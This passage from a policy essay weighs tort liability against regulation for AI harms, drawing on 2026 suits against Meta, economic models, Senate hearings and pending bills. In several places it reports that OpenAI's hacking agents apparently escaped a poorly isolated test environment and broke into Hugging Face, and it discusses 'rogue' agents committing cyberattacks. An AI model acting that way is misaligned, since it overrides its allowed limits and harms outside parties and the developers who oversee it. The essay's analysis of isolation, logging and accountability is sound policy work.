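The 2026 cases against social media companies are the closest test yet of liability for harm from software that millions of people use. In Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley said that becoming addicted to social media as a child had worsened her mental health. To avoid a Section 230 defense, her lawyers based their case on design features such as autoplay, not on users' posts. In March a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial, and both companies appealed in July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

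A $6 million verdict is trivial for Meta, but thousands of similar suits are pending, and 2,000 such verdicts would total $12 billion. Nobody knows yet whether other juries would agree. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta settled the next Los Angeles case during jury selection. Snap, the other defendant, settled a few days later.

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta for violating the state's consumer protection law and for public nuisance. In March a jury found 75,000 willful violations, according to Cibola Citizen's *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Pay $942 Million, Overhaul Youth Protections*. The maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation brought the total to $375 million. The state had wanted $2.2 billion, but a juror told DW that the jury had compromised on how many teenagers were affected.

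In August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on the nuisance claim, comparing the harm Meta's platforms do to children to pollution from factories. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, limited minors in New Mexico to 90 hours of use a month, and required warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots. The total of $942 million equals about six days of Meta's 2025 profit, and its share price hardly moved, according to the Associated Press's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Meta said it would appeal.

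Huamani and Schuettler (2026) report in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* that the judge did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendation algorithms. He reasoned that the whole industry uses these features and that restricting only Meta would put it at a disadvantage. A dangerous practice can therefore be harder to stop in court when every company has adopted it.

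In October, another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading residents about privacy and harmful content. The case grew out of the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. The jury had counted more than 43 million violations, and the judge cut the resulting penalty from $219.5 billion, according to *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty* (Vanian, 2026). Meta expects to win on appeal. The law and the maximum penalty per violation were the same as in the child safety case, but the starting penalty was almost 600 times as high because the juries counted violations so differently. Neither figure measures harm. Penalties this unpredictable may frighten a company, but it can't use them to judge how much a precaution is worth.

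The largest change in Meta's conduct came from a settlement. Twenty-nine states had sued it in 2023, and the first trial opened in Oakland on August 18, 2026. Eight days later, before Mark Zuckerberg was due to testify, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It will pay at least $12 billion over ten years and up to $17.1 billion. The minimum averages $1.2 billion a year, or about 0.6 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue.

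Meta also agreed to limit teenagers to two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram and to lock them out from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the restriction. It will hide the number of likes, mute most notifications during school hours and offer a feed without algorithmic personalization. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists these terms. The time limit directly reduces what Meta can sell to advertisers, unlike the helpline pop-ups that chatbot companies added after individual suits.

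The changes have gaps, though. Infinite scroll stays, and the states apparently have to keep the independent auditor's reports confidential, according to experts interviewed for *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026). The daily limit and night block initially last only five years, CyberInsider reports. It's also too early to know whether the changes will make teenagers healthier. The settlement ended the trial before a jury could decide whether Meta's design had harmed them, and researchers still disagree about which features matter.

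Meta will owe the remaining $5 billion only if TikTok and YouTube accept similar limits and make matching payments. Meta's daily limit would then fall to one hour. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, found no precedent for a company paying state officials to impose rules on its competitors. The 1998 tobacco settlement had a related provision. It let the companies pay less if they lost business to manufacturers that hadn't joined, unless states made those manufacturers set money aside too.

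This could fix the problem that stopped Biedscheid, because no company would lose teenagers to a rival with looser rules. But it gives states a financial reason to settle on whatever terms the rivals will accept. TikTok's September deal with Alabama pays the state $116.2 million now and another $183.8 million if enough other states settle. Keller considers the product commitments in that deal weak compared with Meta's. She also objects that officials and companies negotiate these deals in private and can agree on restrictions that the First Amendment might not let a legislature impose.

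### Which of AI's diffuse harms these suits can reach

The shopping assistant is a good target for a lawsuit. One developer made one mistake that hurt every user in the same way, and the developer's records would show who overpaid and by how much. If its terms block a class action, a state can still sue for penalties and repayment. States could also sue the developer of an AI companion designed to make lonely people feel guilty for logging off. The harm would vary from user to user, but the design decision would be the same for everyone, and a state suing over deception usually wouldn't have to trace each user's injury.

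Harms caused by the whole industry are much harder for a court to stop. Suppose ten companies' models each write a tenth of the fake reviews on the internet. If a court stops one company, its customers can switch to the other nine, and the number of fake reviews may not fall. The court would have to restrain all ten, including any that are abroad or give their models away.

Courts don't make a company pay for jobs lost to lawful competition. A translator who loses her work to cheaper software suffers a real loss, but her former clients gain from the lower price. Charging developers for every lost job would discourage useful products along with harmful ones. Concentrated power has no market price, so nobody could calculate the damages. Antitrust law forbids some ways of gaining power, but not growing large by making a better product.

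The best argument for using lawsuits here is that tobacco was an industry-wide harm too. The states sued all the major manufacturers together, which ended up raising the price of every pack. They could try the same with AI-assisted fraud against their unemployment programs, where they could measure their own losses, and divide the cost among companies by market share. States can also act when Congress hasn't, as they did when they got a time limit for teenagers from Meta and Congress had passed nothing comparable.

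The case against liability relies on the same history. Cigarettes are much alike, researchers had measured the damage for decades, and the cost to the public was enormous, yet the settlement came 34 years after the official warning. AI models differ from each other and change within months, and for most of these harms no state can show comparable costs. A settlement also binds only the companies that sign it. A campaigner told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that only Congress can permanently require protections on every platform.

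States are at least suing sooner. The states sued Meta 13 years after Instagram launched, and Meta agreed to the new limits three years later. Florida sued OpenAI three and a half years after ChatGPT came out. If that case takes as long as the one against Meta, it will end in 2029, and any changes OpenAI agrees to will apply to models that don't exist yet.

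## Deciding what to leave to liability and what to regulate

A regulator can require a precaution before a model goes on sale, without waiting for someone to sue, and then inspect the developer to make sure it complied. But it can also require the wrong precaution, and it has to inspect careful companies as well as careless ones. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares the two approaches on four factors.

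The first factor is who understands the risks better. If the company does, the law can let it choose its own precautions and make it pay for any harm that results. If the government does, it should set the rules. The next two factors are whether the company has enough money to pay for the harm and whether victims can identify it to sue. If either answer is no, regulation works better, because an inspector can still stop the company from doing something dangerous.

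The last factor is how much liability and regulation each cost to run. If 1,000 companies do something risky and ten of them cause an accident each year, courts have ten cases to decide, while a regulator has 1,000 companies to inspect. Liability mostly loses this advantage for frontier AI because so few companies train the most capable models.

| | Ordinary harm, such as wrong medical advice | Catastrophic harm, such as a pathogen | Diffuse harm, such as scam messages |
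|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer | The developer knows the model, the government knows the threat | Each sees only part of it |
| Can the developer pay? | Yes, unless it is small | No | Usually |
| Would it face a suit? | Often, if it keeps logs | Perhaps, but too late | Rarely, except from a state |
| Which system costs less to run? | Liability, since few users get hurt | Regulation, since few companies could cause it | Regulation, since each claim is tiny |
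| Better main tool | Liability | Regulation | Regulation, or suits by states |

The knowledge row is the most debatable for catastrophes. A developer can test whether its model will explain how to grow a virus, but intelligence agencies and public health laboratories know more about which steps terrorists find difficult, and have good reasons not to publish what they know. So neither side can estimate the risk well alone. But even a perfectly informed developer would spend too little on preventing a disaster it couldn't pay for, so the second row matters more here than the first.

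The table shows only that regulation has a better chance than liability of preventing diffuse harm. An agency that can't measure the damage from fake reviews will also struggle to write a sensible rule about them.

### Using both

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows mathematically that using both liability and regulation is generally better than relying on either one. Regulators don't know each company's risks, and companies don't expect to pay for all the harm they do, so each system can make up for some of the other's weakness.

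In a hypothetical case with two developers, spending *x* million dollars on care cuts each one's chance of an accident to 10/(1 + *x*) percent, as in the Takata example. An accident would do $1 billion of harm at one developer and $9 billion at the other. Both could pay for the harm, but victims have only a 36 percent chance of winning. The regulator knows that one developer is riskier but can't tell which, so it has to set the same standard for both.

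| | Safer developer spends | Riskier developer spends | Total cost of care and expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for society | $9 million | $29 million | $78 million |
| Liability alone | $5 million | $17 million | $89 million |
| Regulation alone | $21 million | $21 million | $87 million |
| Both, with a $9 million minimum | $9 million | $17 million | $86 million |

Regulation alone makes the safer developer spend too much on safety and the riskier one too little. Under liability alone, each developer responds to its own risk, but both spend too little. The best combination is a low minimum that raises the safer developer's spending to the right level, with liability leading the riskier one to spend more than the minimum. Combining them saves little in this example, but the minimum is less than half what the regulator would require without liability.

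But if the riskier developer had only $1 billion and couldn't pay full damages, liability would get it to spend just $5 million, and the best minimum would go back up to $21 million. So regulators can't count on liability to make up for a lenient standard when the harm could be catastrophic.

### Centerpiece or gap-filler

Weil agrees that existing tort law deters very large harms too weakly, but he would strengthen it instead of giving the job to a regulator. He starts from the fact that developers impose risks on people who get none of the profit. Economists call this an externality and usually recommend making whoever creates the risk pay for it.

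A tax suits climate change because a ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it, and nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular factory. Weil thinks AI is closer to the reverse, because nobody can say in advance how much danger one training decision adds, but after an accident it will often be possible to trace the harm to a particular system and its developer. He therefore prefers to charge developers after harm occurs.

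Weil also doubts that regulators would know what to require. They can make companies adopt precautions that already work, but nobody yet knows how to make very capable AI systems reliably safe. A developer that expects to pay for every accident has a reason to look for new precautions, while one that only has to follow rules doesn't.

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, give tort law an important but subsidiary role. By Weil's account, they worry that it can't deal with very large harms, that courts will adapt it too slowly, and that overconfident developers will ignore the threat of damages. Weil replies that legislatures could set the rules before anyone gets hurt. Legislatures could also require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, which would give the insurer, a more cautious company, a say in whether to release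 a model.

This reply moves Weil closer to his opponents, because if a developer can't release a model until an insurer approves it, the insurer is running a licensing system. He calls the arrangement "a bit of a hybrid" but still considers liability central, since the insurer would base its decision on expected damages.

Ramakrishnan has since become more critical of tort law. In his 2026 article, he calls it "actively perverse" in some respects. Society depends heavily on developers to discover what their models can do, and liability may discourage them from looking. He wants government bodies or neutral experts to have the power to investigate and reduce risks before anyone gets hurt.

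Weil has the better argument about research, because no agency can order a company to invent a reliable way of controlling an AI system. But many useful rules don't require such an invention. Developers already know how to isolate a test environment, keep logs, guard a model against theft and report a break-in. Weil thinks developers that expect to pay for accidents would do these things without a rule. OpenAI apparently failed to isolate the environment from which its agents attacked Hugging Face, but it faced today's weak liability rather than the stronger kind Weil proposes.

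His case for making liability the centerpiece therefore depends on punitive damages for near misses. Those awards probably couldn't work unless the Supreme Court changed its position, so it would be imprudent to delay regulating catastrophic risks in the hope that it will.

The Trump administration also favors liability, but under existing laws. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). He and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Weil thinks liability needs new laws. He told Bloomberg that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law."

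### Would it slow useful AI?

Some critics think developers already face too much liability. According to NBC News, Senator Cynthia Lummis's office argued in 2025 that outdated liability rules expose developers to "unbounded legal risk" even when trained professionals use their tools. Weil says van der Merwe and his coauthors partly share this concern because they worry that strict liability might hinder innovation.

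Weil answers that strict liability, applied correctly, discourages only products whose risks exceed their benefits. That is true if the developer collects all the benefits. Suppose a medical model would earn its developer $20 million, cause $50 million of expected harm, and save patients another $100 million that the developer can't charge for because of competition. Society would gain $70 million, but under strict liability the developer would lose $30 million, so it wouldn't release the model.

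Weil would let the government subsidize such products. A subsidy of slightly more than $30 million would bring the model to market, and the developer would still have a reason to reduce the $50 million of harm. Exempting the developer from liability would also bring the model to market, but would remove that reason. Getting the subsidy to the right products would be difficult. Even for vaccines, where only a few products were at risk, Congress didn't act until 1986.

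Weil also says that since Congress strengthened nuclear regulation in 1974, the rules have almost entirely stifled the development of nuclear power, which he considers much safer than coal or gas. His example is a reason to be wary of strict rules, but it doesn't show that liability would do less damage. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) argues that judges and state legislators lack the tools to manage AI risks consistently and fairly. A developer that can't predict what courts will decide may hold back useful products along with dangerous ones.

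### Races between developers

Even perfect liability wouldn't stop developers from racing each other. Suppose two developers can each release a model now or test it for six more months. If one releases early while the other waits, it takes $8 billion of profit from its rival. Releasing early also adds $3 billion to the model's expected harm. Courts will make the developer pay for all of that harm, but it will still be $5 billion better off than if both had waited.

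| | Rival waits | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Developer waits | $0 | −$8 billion |
| Developer releases early | +$5 billion | −$3 billion |

Whatever the rival does, a developer makes more money by releasing early. When both do it, neither takes any business from the other, but each expects to pay $3 billion in damages. Both would be better off if a regulator made them wait. (The example leaves out what users gain from getting the models six months sooner, which could justify some haste.)

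Higher damages could stop this race if they made releasing early cost more than $8 billion. But such damages would exceed the harm, and the right amount would change with the profits at stake. A required testing period is simpler, provided it applies to every serious competitor.

In another kind of race, one company's conduct makes a different company less careful. Weil imagines that Meta publishes a model from which Chinese laboratories learn enough to catch up. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead and releases a system that injures people. The injured could sue OpenAI, but Weil concedes that no court could plausibly hold Meta liable for its part. He thinks this may justify regulating the release of open models directly.

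Developers could also move to countries with weaker liability. Foreign developers would still be liable for harm they did in the United States, but victims would have trouble collecting from a company with few assets there. In *The limits of liability*, Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments, but he admits in his other essay that one between the United States and China may not be feasible. National regulation has a similar problem, though a regulator can keep a foreign model out of government offices and domestic data centers.

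Governments are hard to deter too. Weil notes that the law often shields them from suits and that officials care more about political consequences than about damages, which taxpayers would pay. If a government took over the leading AI laboratories, liability would have little influence on how the laboratories behaved.

### Where rules and lawsuits meet

If the law uses both liability and regulation, a legislature has to decide whether meeting a safety standard protects a developer from lawsuits. California's SB 813, as first drafted in 2025, took the same approach as the Ohio bill on private verifiers. Under the draft, a state-approved private organization could certify an AI model, and certification would give the developer a defense against claims for injury or property damage.

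Suppose that during certification a developer finds a flaw the standard doesn't cover. Fixing it would cost $2 million and prevent $15 million of expected harm. If victims have a 36 percent chance of winning, the fix saves the developer $5.4 million in expected damages, so it makes the fix. With a complete defense, the developer would save nothing in damages and have no legal reason to fix the flaw.

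The argument for such a defense is that certification would be voluntary, so developers need a reward for letting inspectors in. The trade could be worthwhile if inspectors would find many dangers that developers would otherwise miss. But a smaller reward might get most of the benefit. A legislature could protect certified developers from punitive damages while leaving them liable for victims' losses, so the developer in the example would still make the fix.

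American courts usually treat compliance with a safety rule as evidence of care but not proof. Federal approval can block a state-law claim, as it does for the warnings on generic drugs.

In many states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence in itself if the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident. If the law had required secure isolation for tests of hacking agents, Hugging Face could have pointed to OpenAI's violation instead of paying experts to argue about what a careful developer would do. It would still have had to prove that the violation caused the break-in. But an outdated rule could make a company automatically negligent for using a newer, safer method, so the law should let the company show that its method was at least as safe.

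*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal force, because American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not just by what is common. A developer therefore can't defend poor monitoring by showing that its rivals are equally lax. A published standard also gives the plaintiff's lawyer something specific to compare the developer's practices with.

Duties to keep logs and report incidents would strengthen both liability and regulation. *Liability Rules and Standards*, from the US government agency NTIA, notes that people harmed by AI may struggle to prove it or even to recognize it. If logs and reports raised victims' chance of winning from 20 to 50 percent, a developer's expected damages would be two and a half times as high, even if awards stayed the same size. Regulators could use the same records to find dangerous practices before anyone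 sued.

The law could treat facts and analysis differently, as it does for hospitals, so that developers don't avoid keeping written records. If a developer's agents broke into a company, the developer would have to report it and hand over the logs, but its engineers' later discussion of what went wrong couldn't be used as evidence in court. This wouldn't protect a developer that had ignored a warning before the accident.

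The remaining choice is how much state law a federal statute should preempt, and it could undo the others. A single federal standard would spare developers from following fifty sets of rules, but most tort law is also state law. A statute that preempted only states' AI regulations would still let victims bring ordinary tort claims. If it also blocked those claims and created no federal claim in their place, developers would pay nothing for harm from dangers the federal regulator had missed.

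The drafts differ on how much state law they would override. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, proposed by two House members, would override some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Trump America AI Act, a Senate draft, would block certain state AI rules but let states offer more protection than the federal law does. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the Senate draft may also leave substantial room for general state laws, despite its promise of a single federal rulebook. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, would add to state tort law instead of replacing it, according to the institute's *Product Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026).

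### The Senate hearing

On September 30, 2026, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on attacks by AI agents. Its chairman, Republican Josh Hawley, wanted developers to pay for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. If a product crashes a hospital's emergency room or shuts down a bank, he said, "it's the people who made it who should be responsible."

Most of the other Republicans worried more about falling behind China, while Democrats focused on mandatory standards and reviews, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

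Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a US Senate subcommittee that state tort law was flexible enough to deal with many new situations. But he warned that hacking laws often require intent, a test written for human criminals. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm suggested letting people sue developers and deployers when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. He wanted strict liability for serious injuries and deaths connected to such attacks.

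Other witnesses asked for measures that liability can't provide. Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models, wanted Congress to give independent researchers the same access employees have during development. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 partly in protest, wanted developers to show their incident logs to outsiders. He also suggested limiting the resources developers devote to making AI systems more capable, which would address the race directly, while liability would only change how much each accident costs them.

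Sam Altman declined Hawley's invitation to attend. OpenAI said it had received the invitation only the previous Friday and wanted to work on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar." The company didn't say who should pay when its models cause harm. Hawley complained that AI executives say "we're not responsible for it" after warning that their product is out of control.

AI companies have been more open to regulation than to liability. By late November, Anthropic had delayed training its next model and was asking for mandatory checks on AI, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic slams the brakes on AI development (again). Should we be worried?* A developer may sincerely want such checks because they would also hold back its competitors, as in the race example. It may also hope that passing them will help it in court. Developers have strong reasons to deny that they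 owe anything in their existing lawsuits, so we can learn little from their arguments there about what laws they would accept.

### What the proposals would change

Most of the proposals are still at an early stage. Any federal bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

| Proposal | Status | Main change for a developer |
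|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced October 2026 | Damages or prosecution if poor safeguards let its agents hack |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft, October 2026 | Liability for its agents' harm even if it was careful |
| AI LEAD Act | Introduced in the Senate, 2025 | Product liability claims in federal court |
| Bill from Senate negotiators | No text by mid-September 2026 | The government could block a release |
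| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | Audits, incident reports and penalties |
| RISE Act | Introduced in the Senate, 2025 | Immunity for many errors when professionals use its product |
| White House accord | Signed September 2026 | Voluntary controls and audits |

The AI Agent Accountability Act, proposed by Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would amend the main federal hacking law. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards on an agent that it knew or should have known could hack. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage. Federal and state prosecutors could charge both (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, in Chinese).

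This would help a victim like Hugging Face, which would no longer have to show that OpenAI intended the break-in. Murphy also said executives could go to jail. That threat deters executives even when their company has no money to pay damages, and they can't insure against it. It also gives someone with authority a personal reason to ask about safety, which was missing at GM. But the bill covers only hacking, so it wouldn't affect a chatbot that encourages suicide or a model that helps make a pathogen.

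Representative Lori Trahan's Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act is broader. Stanciuc reports that it would make developers responsible for harm their agents cause even if they took reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Strict liability of this kind should make developers more careful about ordinary harm, but it could deter less than negligence liability does when the harm far exceeds their assets.

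The AI LEAD Act would settle whether AI is a product. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* says the bill wouldn't require particular safety steps. That makes it the closest of these bills to Weil's idea of governing through incentives. Individuals, groups of individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could sue under it.

Under this bill, a court could infer a design defect from the accident itself if defects ordinarily cause that kind of accident, according to the law firm Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*. The patient who received the wrong dose might then win without an expert who could explain the model's mistake, much as in Europe. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a business that deployed the model could ask to be dismissed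 from the case if the developer was available and solvent. If the developer was bankrupt, the business could remain a defendant, which would give it a reason to check a small developer's work before using its model.

The bill under negotiation in the Senate relies more on regulation. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe. The developer could challenge that decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would override state AI laws and that the negotiators disagree about who should run the safety tests.

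A power to block models could affect a developer far more than a remote chance of bankruptcy does. Suppose a $400 billion developer has a model that would earn $1 billion a month and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster that would ruin the company. The expected cost of the disaster to shareholders is $40 million. A six-month block would cost them $6 billion if rivals took the sales, so even a 10 percent chance of one has an expected cost of $600 million. A block would also cost the developer money right away, even if no one had been hurt. But the power's value depends on how well tests identify dangerous models, and a mistaken block would deprive users of a useful one.

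The Great American AI Act would make large developers publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, submit to outside audits and report incidents to federal and state regulators, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). A developer that broke its own plan could then face penalties before anyone was hurt. Because developers might respond by promising little in their plans, the draft would let the Commerce Department set some minimum standards.

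Lummis's RISE Act would reduce liability by making AI developers immune from civil liability for their products' errors when a doctor or another licensed professional uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish the product's known limitations and keep them up to date. The immunity would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct (bill text at Congress.wiki). If a hospital's doctors used the health assistant and its mistakes cost patients $50 million, the developer might pay nothing. The disclosures would help doctors avoid weaknesses the developer knew about, but the developer would have less reason to look for others.

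The White House accord, which Trump called "morally binding," creates no new legal liability. The companies that signed it accepted responsibility for developing their technology safely but didn't promise to pay damages. On December 3, the White House said six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

The accord could still matter in court. If voluntary standards influence what judges and juries consider reasonable, negligence would be easier to prove against a developer that skipped its promised audit. Ohm also told the senators that the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could help hold AI companies accountable. The ban might apply to a company that advertised safety commitments it wasn't keeping. The administration's AI task force demanded on October 9 that companies immediately disclose incidents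 and repair the harm, but *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that the task force didn't specify the consequences of refusing.
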